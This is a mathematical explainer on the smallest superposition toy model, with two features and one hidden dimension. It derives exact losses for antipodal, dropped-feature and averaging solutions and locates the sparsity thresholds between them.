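# Exact solutions of the smallest superposition toy models

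## What is the smallest superposition model, and what does it mean to solve it exactly?

A superposition toy model is a very small neural network that has to pass a list of numbers through a space with fewer dimensions than the list has entries, and then rebuild the list. In general, some of the list is lost. But if most entries are zero most of the time, the network can do better than keeping a few entries and dropping the rest. It can let several entries share one dimension, which causes errors only when two of them are non-zero together. This sharing is called superposition. Researchers who study the insides of large networks suspect it explains why single neurons there often respond to several unrelated things.

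Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In early experiments, they compressed 20 entries into 5 dimensions and found that the network represented more of them as the data became sparser. So many things changed at once that they found it hard to isolate the cause of any one change, so they reduced the problem to two entries and one dimension. Jared Kaplan and Martin Wattenberg, both co-authors, had independently identified this as the simplest case to understand, and Wattenberg worked out how to compute exact losses for it. The paper still lists as an open question whether any model of superposition has a closed-form solution (a formula, as opposed to a numerical search), and claims only some progress for the two-entry case.

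### The network and its loss

The input is a vector x of n numbers. Each coordinate xᵢ is a feature, which stands for something that may or may not be present in the data, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity. Otherwise, with probability p = 1 − S, it is active and takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues note that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice. The features are independent and all have the same S.

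The network first compresses the input to h = Wx, where W is a table of adjustable weights with m rows and n columns, and m is smaller than n. Column Wᵢ is the direction that feature i gets in the m-dimensional hidden space. With a single hidden dimension a "direction" is just one number, positive or negative, so two features need only W = [w₁, w₂]. To rebuild the input, the network uses the same weights again, transposed, adds an adjustable constant bᵢ (the bias) to each output, and applies a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

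x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

This is called a tied ReLU model because it uses W both to encode and to decode, so each feature i has a single hidden direction, Wᵢ. The entry in row i and column j of WᵀW is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. When i ≠ j, this is how strongly feature j leaks into the output for feature i. The error from this leakage is called interference.

The loss is the average squared error, with a weight Iᵢ, the importance, on each feature:

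L = E[ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ]

In the two-feature model, the first feature has importance 1 and the extra feature has importance I. Solving the model means finding the W and b that minimize L for each S and I.

### Three inputs by hand

One example has W = [1, −1] and no bias. Its two features point in opposite directions along the one hidden dimension, so they form an antipodal pair.

For the input (0.8, 0), the hidden value is h = 0.8. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU changes the −0.8 to zero, so the output is (0.8, 0), which matches the input exactly. For (0, 0.8), the hidden value is −0.8, multiplying by Wᵀ gives (−0.8, 0.8), and the output after the ReLU is (0, 0.8), which also matches. A single hidden value can represent either feature here because its sign shows which one is active.

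The scheme fails on the input (0.8, 0.5), where h = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0). Both coordinates are off by 0.5, so with equal importance the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In general, when both features are active, both outputs are off by the smaller of the two values. No decoder could reliably recover this input from h, because the input (0.3, 0) produces the same hidden value.

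The alternative W = [1, 0] stores the first feature and ignores the second. Like the antipodal pair, it reconstructs (0.8, 0) exactly. On (0, 0.8) it outputs (0, 0), a squared error of 0.64, while the antipodal pair has no error. On (0.8, 0.5) it outputs (0.8, 0), a squared error of 0.25, which is half the antipodal pair's error. Which of the two is better therefore depends on how often the features are active together.

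### The three fates of a feature

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen to a feature, and the columns of W show which one has occurred.

- A dropped feature has Wᵢ = 0, so its output is the constant ReLU(bᵢ) whatever the input.
- A feature with a dedicated dimension has a column of length 1 at right angles to every other non-zero column. With zero bias, the network rebuilds it perfectly.
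- A feature in superposition has a non-zero column that overlaps with at least one other.

If the network drops a feature and always outputs zero for it, the average squared error is p/3, since a uniform value between 0 and 1 has mean square 1/3. Setting the bias to the feature's mean, p/2, lowers the error to p/3 − p²/4. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), which studies the same network with thousands of features, gives a more general formula that reduces to this one when feature values are uniform between 0 and 1.

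### Why a linear model never gains

Remove the ReLU, so that x′ = WᵀWx + b, and sharing a dimension stops paying. The best bias makes the average output correct, which leaves only the deviations of the features from their means. These are uncorrelated, with the same variance σ² = p/3 − p²/4, so the loss is σ² times

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Elhage and colleagues adapted this expression from earlier work on linear networks with Gaussian inputs. The variance argument above shows that it also applies to the toy model's inputs. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum is interference.

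For two features in one dimension a few lines of algebra settle the matter. Write u = w₁² and v = w₂², and let the extra feature be the less important one, so I ≤ 1. The expression becomes

(1 − u)² + I(1 − v)² + (1 + I)uv = 1 + I − (u + Iv)(2 − u − v)

Let t = u + v. Since I ≤ 1, u + Iv is at most t, so for t below 2 the product on the right is at most t(2 − t), which never exceeds 1. For t of 2 or more, the product is zero or negative. The expression is therefore at least I, and W = [1, 0] reaches this minimum, so dropping the less important feature is optimal. At I = 1, other weights with t = 1 are equally good. W = [1, −1] gives 1 + I, the same value as storing nothing. Sparsity enters only through the common factor σ², so it cannot change which weights are best.

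Untying the weights would not let a linear decoder recover both features of an antipodal pair accurately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which active features always have the value 1. The best linear readout of the hidden value x₁ − x₂ explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however sparse the data. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as p goes to zero.

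The linear result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the network has a bias. Without one, it cannot subtract the means, and with equal importance the best linear weights become [1/√2, 1/√2], with loss p/3 − p²/4 compared with p/3 for [1, 0]. In this averaging solution, both outputs equal the mean of the two inputs. The loss is lower because both features have a positive mean, but the outputs still do not distinguish one feature from the other. The second assumption is that the loss counts errors on inactive features. The blog post *Alternative Models of Superposition* drops those errors from the loss and fits dozens of features into two dimensions with no nonlinearity.

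### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

With the ReLU in place the average over inputs is harder to take, because the function has a kink. Kaplan's trick was to sort the inputs by how many features are active. Any particular pattern with k active features has probability pᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ, so

L = SⁿL₀ + pSⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²Sⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ

where Lₖ adds up the average loss on each of the patterns with exactly k active features. For two features this is just L = S²L₀ + pSL₁ + p²L₂.

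The L₀ part, the loss on the all-zero input, is Σᵢ Iᵢ ReLU(bᵢ)². It penalises positive biases and does nothing else. L₁ is the one-active loss, and without a bias it takes one line, since each integral of x² from 0 to 1 gives 1/3:

L₁ = ⅓ [ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ]

Apart from the factor in front, this is the linear expression with a ReLU around the dot product. The ReLU makes superposition possible because negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active.

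In the worked example, W = [1, −1] has zero one-active loss, so its entire loss is in the p² term. For W = [1, 0], both L₁ and L₂ equal I/3, because the model drops the second feature whenever it is active, and the total loss is (pS + p²)I/3 = pI/3. Halving p therefore halves the loss from dropping a feature but quarters the loss of the antipodal pair, so the pair must have the lower loss once the features are sparse enough. The next section derives this threshold.

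How quickly the one-active part takes over depends on n as well as S. The probabilities below follow directly from the binomial formula.

| Features n | Sparsity S | None active | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

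Inputs with two active features are (n − 1)p/(2S) times as common as inputs with one. At S = 0.99, this ratio is about 1/200 for two features and about 1/2 for a hundred. "High sparsity" here means that np, the average number of active features, is well below 1. Guo and colleagues run experiments with 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, so almost no input has just one active feature even though the sparsity is 0.995.

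Even when np is small, the one-active loss dominates only if it is nonzero, and for the antipodal pair it is zero. When several solutions have zero one-active loss, the loss on the rare inputs with two active features determines which is best.

### Three meanings of "exact"

Papers on these models call a result exact, or a closed form, after quite different calculations, and the answers need not agree.

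The least demanding way to solve the model is to pick a few plausible weight settings, compute the loss of each as a formula in S and I, and compare them. Elhage and colleagues do this for W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and call it a "toy model of the toy model". Each formula is exact, and so is the point where two of them cross. At a crossing between the two lowest losses, the best weights on the list jump from one setting to another, which is a first-order transition. But this method finds only the best setting on the list, and one left off may have lower loss. Shi and colleagues flag this problem in their own example, where the antipodal pair has loss 2p² and dropping a feature has loss p, so the pair is better for p below 1/2. If the dropped feature's output is its mean instead of zero, the loss from dropping it falls to p(1 − p), and the pair is better only for p below 1/3.

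A stronger result minimises over all weights. Tom McGrath of DeepMind did this for two features and one dimension in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper. He split the input distribution into its zero and non-zero parts and replaced the ReLU with a restriction on the region of integration, which leaves ordinary polynomials to integrate. The full loss surface has a minimum missing from the candidate list, with both weights near 1/√2. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution with uncorrelated features. Gerraty (2023), in the conference talk *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, does the same kind of calculation and writes out the critical points. Both calculations leave out the bias, so they minimise over all values of w₁ and w₂ only for a network with b = 0.

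The third calculation changes the data. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) assume that every input has exactly one active feature, which they treat as the limit of very sparse inputs. All terms from L₂ upwards vanish, leaving a closed formula for the loss with any number of features, any number of hidden dimensions and a bias. They use it to study solutions in which the features form regular polygons in two dimensions. The formula does not contain S, so it cannot give the sparsity at which one solution's loss falls below another's. Their data also contain no empty inputs, whereas in the original model empty inputs become the most common kind as S approaches 1. This affects the bias, because the best constant output for a dropped feature is 1/(2n) here but p/2 in the original model, where it shrinks to zero in the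 sparse limit.

All three differ from work on very large models. *The Persian Rug* (2024) obtains analytic results by letting the number of interchangeable features grow without bound, and Guo and colleagues treat interference in that regime as Gaussian noise. With only two features, or a handful, interference doesn't average out in this way, so the position of each vector matters.

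## When does an antipodal pair beat dropping a feature?

Elhage and colleagues compare three settings of the two weights. W = [1, 0] stores the first feature and drops the extra one, W = [0, 1] does the reverse, and the antipodal pair W = [1, −1] stores both. (Swapping the signs to [−1, 1] changes nothing, because the output depends only on products of the weights.) The paper includes a phase diagram showing which setting has the lowest loss at each sparsity and importance, but gives the loss formulas only in a linked notebook. With zero bias, the formulas can be derived from the definitions in a few lines.

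### The three losses

Dropping the extra feature, with W = [1, 0], gives a loss of Ip/3, as in the worked example. By the same argument, dropping the first feature instead, with W = [0, 1], gives a loss of p/3, because that feature has weight 1 in the loss.

With the antipodal pair, each output is too low by the smaller of the two inputs. If x₁ is larger, for instance, the output is (x₁ − x₂, 0), so both coordinates are off by x₂. The weighted squared error is therefore (1 + I)·min(x₁, x₂)².

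The smaller input is zero unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². When both are active, the average is an integral over the unit square. The half of the square where x₂ is the smaller contributes as much as the other half, so

E[min(x₁, x₂)²] = 2 ∫₀¹ ∫₀^x₁ x₂² dx₂ dx₁ = 2 ∫₀¹ x₁³/3 dx₁ = 1/6

The three losses are therefore:

- L[1, 0] = Ip/3
- L[0, 1] = p/3
- L[1, −1] = p²(1 + I)/6

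Gerraty's formula for the bias-free loss at arbitrary weights and equal importance is an independent check on the expressions above. At I = 1, both give p/3 for weights (1, 0) and p²/3 for weights (−1, 1).

It helps to see where each loss comes from. The table gives the average weighted squared error on each kind of input.

| Active features | Probability | W = [1, 0] | W = [0, 1] | W = [1, −1] |
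|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | S² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | pS | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Extra only | pS | I/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | p² | I/3 | 1/3 | (1 + I)/6 |

When only the extra feature is active, the pair's average error is I/3 lower than that of W = [1, 0]. When both are active, it is higher by (1 + I)/6 − I/3 = (1 − I)/6. At equal importance this difference is zero, because for uniform values the inputs where the pair does worse balance those where it does better. In the earlier worked example, the pair had twice the squared error of W = [1, 0] on the input (0.8, 0.5), but on (0.5, 0.8) the pair has squared error 0.5, while W = [1, 0] has 0.64. So at equal importance, the pair matches W = [1, 0] on average when both features are active and beats it when only the extra feature is active.

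### The threshold in sparsity and importance

When I ≤ 1, the better of the two dropping solutions is W = [1, 0], and the pair has lower loss if

p²(1 + I)/6 < Ip/3

Dividing by p and rearranging gives

p < 2I/(1 + I), or equivalently S > (1 − I)/(1 + I)

When I > 1, the first feature is less important, so the alternative to the antipodal pair is W = [0, 1], which has loss p/3. The condition becomes p < 2/(1 + I), or S > (I − 1)/(1 + I). Replacing I by 1/I turns one condition into the other because multiplying both importances by the same number doesn't change which weights are best.

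| Importance I of the extra feature | Best setting for denser data | Pair has the lowest loss when p is below | That is, when S is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [1, 0] | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | [1, 0] | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | none (all three tie at p = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | [0, 1] | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | [0, 1] | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The regions where each solution is best can be drawn on a diagram with importance increasing from left to right on a logarithmic scale and sparsity increasing from top to bottom. Along the top edge, where every feature is always active, W = [1, 0] is best on the left half and W = [0, 1] on the right half. The antipodal pair's region starts as a single point at the middle of this edge, where all three losses equal 1/3, and widens symmetrically as sparsity increases. At activity p, it covers every importance between p/(2 − p) and (2 − p)/p, which is 1/3 to 3 at p = 0.5 and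 about 1/19 to 19 at p = 0.1. Elhage and colleagues' diagram covers importances from 0.1 to 10, so the pair's region spans its full width once p falls below 0.18.

The size of the gain also depends on importance. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a notebook that walks through the two-feature case, uses S = 0.8 as its sparse example and points out that at least one feature is then zero in 96% of inputs. At this sparsity and equal importance, dropping a feature has loss 0.067 and the pair has loss 0.013. The ratio of the two losses at I = 1 is exactly p, here a fifth. At I = 0.1, however, the pair is slightly worse, with loss 0.0073 compared with 0.0067. When both features are active, the pair puts the same error on both outputs, so the loss on the important feature is p²/6 however small I is, while the saving from storing the extra feature shrinks in proportion to I. For small I the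 threshold is roughly p = 2I, so a feature with a hundredth of the importance is worth storing only if features are active less than about 2% of the time.

The threshold of S = 0 in the row for I = 1 is an artefact of the short list of candidates and does not show that superposition is best whenever S > 0. The list omits the averaging solution, which at equal importance has a lower loss than dropping a feature at every p. At p = 1 its loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for all three candidates. The relevant comparison at equal importance is therefore between the pair and the averaging solution.

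### Why the transition is first-order

The lowest loss on the list is the minimum of three functions of p and I. At the threshold, two of these functions have the same value but different slopes, so the minimum has a kink there. When I = 0.5, the two curves cross at p = 2/3, where both losses are 1/9. Just below the crossing, the pair is best and its loss rises with p at the rate p(1 + I)/3 = 1/3. Just above it, dropping the extra feature is best and the loss rises at the rate I/3 = 1/6. The slope halves at the crossing for every I below 1. Elhage and colleagues call the transition first-order because of this jump in the derivative of the optimal loss. In a footnote, they explain that they use "phase change" for any discontinuous change, whereas physicists often reserve it for a discontinuity that appears only in an infinitely large system.

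The best weights jump at the same point. When the optimum changes from W = [1, 0] to the pair, the extra feature's weight jumps from 0 to −1. On the other side of the diagram, between W = [0, 1] and the pair, the extra feature's weight keeps length 1 while the first feature's weight jumps from zero. The extra feature then shares a dimension it previously had to itself. The paper therefore colours its diagram by both the length of the extra feature's weight and its overlap with the other feature.

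The kink comes from comparing only these three formulas, so it's fairly weak evidence about the full model. Comparing a few fixed weight settings can only produce jumps, since it leaves out the weights in between. If the loss of [1, −t] were lowest at some t that grew smoothly from 0 to 1 as the data became sparser, the three-way comparison would still show a sudden switch. To rule this out, we need the loss at all weights, which Gerraty computed for the bias-free network.

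### Bias and weight penalties

Elhage and colleagues specify the three candidates by their weights alone and do not say whether their closed-form losses include a bias. The networks they train for the matching empirical diagram do have one. The best bias lowers the loss from dropping the extra feature to I(p/3 − p²/4), so the pair needs sparser data to have the lower loss. The thresholds above therefore apply to the network with b = 0, and using the best bias for each candidate would shrink the pair's region in the theoretical diagram.

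The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds an L2 penalty to the bias-free comparison. This penalty discourages large weights by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The post also adds a fourth candidate, W = [0, 0], which stores nothing. This candidate can be best only with the penalty, because its loss without it, p(1 + I)/3, is the sum of the two dropping losses. Its penalty is zero, compared with λ for [1, 0] and [0, 1] and 2λ for the pair.

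The post evaluates the four losses with a symbolic algebra program and animates the diagram as λ goes from 0 to 0.1. Its main effect is easy to work out by hand. If the loss sums the squared errors of the two outputs, as the post's code does, then at equal importance the pair has lower loss than dropping a feature when

p²/3 + 2λ < p/3 + λ

Multiplying by 3 gives p² − p + 3λ < 0, which holds for p between (1 − √(1 − 12λ))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 12λ))/2. So there are now two thresholds. With λ = 0.01 the pair is better for p between about 0.03 and 0.97. Below the lower limit the extra feature is active so rarely that storing it saves less than the additional penalty of 0.01. The two limits meet at λ = 1/12, and above this value the pair is never the best candidate at any sparsity or importance. (Unequal importance only makes it harder for the pair. For I below 1, the largest penalty it can withstand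 is I²/(6(1 + I)), which is at most 1/12, and the case I > 1 mirrors this with 1/(6(1 + I)).)

Under a penalty of constant strength, sufficiently sparse data favour storing nothing, because the reconstruction errors shrink as p falls and the penalty does not. This reverses the usual rule that sparser data favour superposition. In the post's diagrams, stronger penalties similarly lead to one stored feature or none.

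### Other distributions of active values

The calculation uses only two properties of the uniform distribution, the mean square of an active feature and the mean square of the smaller of two active features. Elhage and colleagues suggest in a footnote that exponential or power-law values would be just as natural. Allowing any distribution of non-negative values takes no more work. Negative values must be excluded because if x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0, the pair outputs (0, 0.5), which assigns the value to the wrong feature with the wrong sign.

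Let E[x²] be the mean square of an active feature, and E[min²] the mean square of the smaller of two independent active features. The argument that each output errs by the smaller input did not use the distribution, so the losses become

- L[1, 0] = Ip·E[x²]
- L[0, 1] = p·E[x²]
- L[1, −1] = p²(1 + I)·E[min²]

For I ≤ 1, the pair has lower loss than dropping the extra feature when

p < [I/(1 + I)] · E[x²]/E[min²]

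and for I > 1 the first factor becomes 1/(1 + I). If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the pair is better at every activity below 1.

The ratio E[x²]/E[min²] depends on how unequal two active values tend to be. Multiplying all values by a constant leaves it unchanged. It is at least 1, because the smaller of two values can't exceed either one, and it equals 1 only if every active feature has the same value. When the two features are equally important, the threshold is half this ratio, so an antipodal pair has lower loss than W = [1, 0] whenever each feature is active less than half the time, whatever the distribution of active values.

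The table shows four cases. For exponential values with mean 1, the smaller of two is also exponential, with mean 1/2. The mean square of an exponential variable is twice its squared mean. For the power law, a value exceeds t with probability t^−2.5 for t ≥ 1, so the smaller of two values exceeds t with probability t^−5. A variable with tail t^−a has mean square a/(a − 2).

| Active values | E[x²] | E[min²] | Ratio | Threshold for p at I = 1 | Threshold for p at I = 0.1 |
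|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Power law, exponent 2.5 | 5 | 5/3 | 3 | none: better at every p | 0.27 |
| Exponential | 2 | 1/2 | 4 | none: better at every p | 0.36 |

The pair's advantage grows as the values become more skewed. When one active value is much larger than the other, the error equals the smaller value and the network reconstructs most of the larger one, whereas dropping a feature sometimes loses a very large value. For power laws with exponents between 1 and 2, dropping a feature has infinite expected loss, while the pair's loss is finite. The table also shows that the uniform distribution's threshold of exactly p = 1 at equal importance is a coincidence, which occurs because the mean square of a uniform variable is twice that of the smaller of two such variables.

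Whether an antipodal pair beats dropping the extra feature depends on how often the first feature is active, not on how rare the extra one is. Suppose the first feature is active with probability p₁ and the extra feature with probability p₂. Dropping the extra feature has loss Ip₂·E[x²], and the pair has loss p₁p₂(1 + I)·E[min²]. Both losses are proportional to p₂, so it cancels from the comparison and leaves a condition on p₁ alone. The value of p₂ does affect the choice between the pair and W = [0, 1], which keeps only the extra feature. In that comparison p₁ cancels, and for uniform values the pair has lower loss when p₂ < 2/(1 + I).

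### The two-valued example and its readouts

The first row of that table is Shi and colleagues' example, in which active features always have the value 1. With E[x²] = E[min²] = 1 and I = 1, the general formula reproduces their losses of p and 2p² and their threshold of p = 1/2. The pair does worse here than with uniform values, because when both features are active, the hidden value is 1 − 1 = 0 and the network outputs zero for both.

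Their comparison of the ReLU readout with the best linear one also takes only a few lines to derive. The fraction of a feature's variance that a readout explains, R², is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance. For the ReLU readout, each feature's mean squared error is p², because the output is wrong by 1 exactly when both are active. The variance of a feature that equals 1 with probability p is p(1 − p), so

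R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The best linear readout, with any slope and constant allowed, has an R² equal to the squared correlation between the feature and the hidden value x₁ − x₂. If each feature has variance σ², the covariance of x₁ with x₁ − x₂ is σ² and the variance of x₁ − x₂ is 2σ², so the squared correlation is σ⁴/(σ² · 2σ²) = 1/2. The variance cancels, so the result does not depend on p. This calculation does not assume two-valued features, so the limit of one half also applies to uniform features.

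The best linear estimate of x₁ is p + h/2, where h is the hidden value. This gives p + 1/2 when only x₁ is active, though the correct value is 1, and p − 1/2 when only x₂ is active, though the correct value is 0. Each feature shifts the other's estimate as much as its own, and making the features rarer reduces the signal and the interference together.

| Activity p | R² of the ReLU readout | R² of the best linear readout |
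|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row is the threshold where the pair and dropping a feature have equal loss, and there the ReLU readout explains none of either feature's variance. So having a lower loss than W = [1, 0] is a much weaker condition than storing two features well. Shi and colleagues count features as in superposition only if a decoder recovers each one with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. The ReLU readout meets this condition only when p ≤ ε/(1 + ε), so explaining 90% of the variance requires an activity of at most 1/11.

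For uniform values, each feature has an error of p²/6 and a variance of p/3 − p²/4, so the same calculation gives R² = 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p). The pair now explains at least 90% of the variance only when p is below about 0.17, and R² reaches zero at p = 0.8. Between p = 0.8 and p = 1, the pair still has a lower loss than W = [1, 0] at equal importance, but a network that always output p/2 for both features would have a lower loss than either.

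## What is the best solution when both weights are free?

At equal importance, the antipodal pair has to beat the averaging solution, but some other weights might beat both. To find out, we need the loss for all values of w₁ and w₂. Gerraty worked this out in the 2023 talk for two equally important features and no bias. Gerraty is a PhD student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a network's loss surface to what it learns.

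### Why the loss comes in pieces

With one hidden dimension, the hidden value is h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(w₁h) and ReLU(w₂h). The inputs are never negative, so the signs of the weights determine what the ReLU does.

If both weights have the same sign, w₁h and w₂h are never negative. The ReLU then has no effect, so the network is a linear model without a bias.

If the weights have opposite signs, w₁h and w₂h also have opposite signs, so the ReLU sets one of the two outputs to zero. The sign of h determines which one. When both features are active, the inputs where h = 0 form a straight line from the corner (0, 0) across the unit square. This line leaves the square through the top edge if |w₁| > |w₂| and through the right-hand edge if |w₂| > |w₁|. The integral therefore has a different formula on each side of w₁ + w₂ = 0.

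Since W and −W give the same outputs, the two opposite-sign regions are copies of each other, and every solution comes in two versions.

### Weights of the same sign

Here the error on the first output is (1 − w₁²)x₁ − w₁w₂x₂. To average its square, we need only E[x₁²] = p/3 and E[x₁x₂] = p²/4, the second being the square of the mean p/2. Write u = w₁², v = w₂² and t = u + v. Adding the matching expression for the second output gives

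L = (p/3)[(1 − u)² + (1 − v)² + 2uv] − (p²/2)w₁w₂(2 − u − v)

The square bracket simplifies to 1 + (1 − t)², so

L = (p/3)[1 + (1 − t)²] − (p²/2)w₁w₂(2 − t)

This agrees with the longer polynomial on Gerraty's slides. For a given t below 2, the loss is lowest when w₁w₂ is as large as possible. That happens when the weights are equal, with w₁w₂ = t/2. Substituting this in,

L = p/3 − p²/4 + (1 − t)²(p/3 + p²/4)

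which is lowest at t = 1. When t is 2 or more, the loss is at least 2p/3, so nothing out there competes. The best same-sign weights are therefore w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, the averaging solution, with loss

p/3 − p²/4 = p(1 + 3S)/12

For the input (0.8, 0.5), this network outputs (0.65, 0.65), with a squared error of 0.045, compared with 0.5 for the pair [1, −1]. For (0.8, 0), it outputs (0.4, 0.4), with a squared error of 0.32, while the pair makes no error. In general, each output is off by half the difference between the inputs, so the total squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which averages to the variance of one feature. Each output contributes half of that error, so the averaging solution explains half of each feature's variance at every sparsity.

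The network merges two unrelated features because it has no bias to subtract their means. The loss therefore depends on E[x₁x₂] rather than the covariance. For independent features, E[x₁x₂] is positive whenever both means are positive, so the network merges them as it would correlated features.

### Weights of opposite signs

Let w₁ = a and w₂ = −c, with a and c positive. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference, and the model outputs that feature multiplied by its squared weight. These inputs contribute (pS/3)[(1 − a²)² + (1 − c²)²] to the loss.

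The inputs with both features active take more work. By symmetry we can assume that a is at least as large as c, and write r = c/a. The outputs are a²(x₁ − rx₂) when this is positive, and ra²(rx₂ − x₁) when that is. Write X for the positive part of x₁ − rx₂ and Y for the positive part of rx₂ − x₁. Y is non-zero only on the triangle where x₁ < rx₂, and integrating over this triangle gives

- E[x₁X] = 1/3 − r/4 + r³/24
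- E[X²] = 1/3 − r/2 + r²/3 − r³/12
- E[x₂Y] = r²/8
- E[Y²] = r³/12

Expanding the squares and collecting terms, the average loss when both features are active is

B = 2/3 − a²(2/3 − r/2 + r³/3) + a⁴(1/3 − r/2 + r²/3 − r³/12 + r⁵/12)

and the full loss in this region is

L = (pS/3)[(1 − a²)² + (1 − c²)²] + p²B

This is the formula on Gerraty's slides, written with different letters. Gerraty finds the minimum on the line where the two weights have equal length, r = 1. B is easy to check on that line. Let M be the larger input, k the smaller, and s the common squared weight. One output is s(M − k) and the other is zero, so the squared error is (M − s(M − k))² + k². For two uniform values, E[M² + k²] = 2/3, E[M(M − k)] = 1/4 and E[(M − k)²] = 1/6, so B = 2/3 − s/2 + s²/6, which matches the general formula at r = 1.

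The loss along the line is therefore

L = (2pS/3)(1 − s)² + p²(2/3 − s/2 + s²/6)

Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero and dividing by p gives

(4S/3)(1 − s) = (1 − S)(s/3 − 1/2)

and solving for s,

s = (3 + 5S)/(2(1 + 3S))

Putting this back into the loss gives

L = p²(7 + 25S)/(24(1 + 3S))

As S approaches 1, the squared weight s approaches 1 and the loss approaches p²/3, the value for the fixed pair. On denser data, the best weights are larger in magnitude. At S = 0, s is 1.5, so the weights are about ±1.22, and the loss is 7/24 instead of the fixed pair's 1/3.

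### Why the antipodal weights exceed 1

The pair [1, −1] errs only by giving outputs that are too low. Scaling up the weights amplifies whatever the ReLU lets through, which recovers part of the shortfall, but it also makes the output for a feature active alone too large by a factor of s.

Starting from s = 1, some lengthening lowers the loss at every sparsity below 1. The error on a lone feature is proportional to (1 − s)², which has zero slope at s = 1, while B falls at a rate of 1/6 there. The best amount of lengthening shrinks as inputs with both features active become rare.

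At S = 0.5 the best squared weight is 1.1. The input (0.8, 0) then comes out as (0.88, 0), which adds a squared error of 0.0064. The input (0.8, 0.5) comes out as (0.33, 0), and its squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.471. Averaged over all inputs, the longer weights add 0.0017 to the loss on inputs with one active feature and remove 0.0038 from the loss on inputs with two. The total loss falls slightly, from 0.0833 to 0.0813.

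### The critical sparsity

The pair has the same loss as the averaging solution when

p(1 + 3S)/12 = p²(7 + 25S)/(24(1 + 3S))

Dividing by p and multiplying out gives 2(1 + 3S)² = (1 − S)(7 + 25S), which simplifies to

43S² − 6S − 5 = 0

The only positive root is

S = (3 + 4√14)/43 ≈ 0.418

Dividing by p discards the solution S = 1, where no feature is ever active and both losses are zero. (Gerraty's slide gives this solution as s = 0, which must be an error, since the losses at S = 0 are 1/12 and 7/24.) The averaging solution is best up to a sparsity of 0.418. The antipodal pair has the lower loss above that, when each feature is active less than about 58% of the time.

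| Sparsity S | Loss of averaging solution | Best antipodal weights | Loss of antipodal pair | Loss of [1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | ±1.225 | 0.292 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.111 | ±1.088 | 0.156 | 0.233 |
| 0.418 | 0.109 | ±1.063 | 0.109 | 0.194 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | ±1.049 | 0.081 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.057 | ±1.015 | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| 0.95 | 0.0160 | ±1.003 | 0.0008 | 0.0167 |

The rows for S = 0.3 and S = 0.5 lie on either side of the threshold. Splitting their losses by the number of active features shows what changes between them.

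| Contribution to the loss | Averaging, S = 0.3 | Pair, S = 0.3 | Averaging, S = 0.5 | Pair, S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature active | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| Both active | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.080 |
| Total | 0.111 | 0.156 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

The averaging solution does well when both features are active and badly when only one is, while the pair does the opposite. At S = 0.3, 49% of inputs have both features active and 42% have exactly one. At S = 0.5, the shares are 25% and 50%. This shift nearly halves the pair's loss but barely changes the averaging solution's loss.

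The exact length of the antipodal weights has little effect on where the crossing falls. The fixed pair [1, −1] has loss p²/3, which equals the averaging solution's loss, p/3 − p²/4, at p = 4/7, or S = 3/7 ≈ 0.429. The threshold moves from its fixed-weight value of S = 0 mostly because the comparison now includes the averaging solution, and adjusting the antipodal weights moves it back by only about 0.01.

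The averaging solution always explains half of each feature's variance, so the pair also explains half at the crossing. Just above that sparsity, 0.418, the best network stores both features in opposite directions but still reconstructs them rather poorly.

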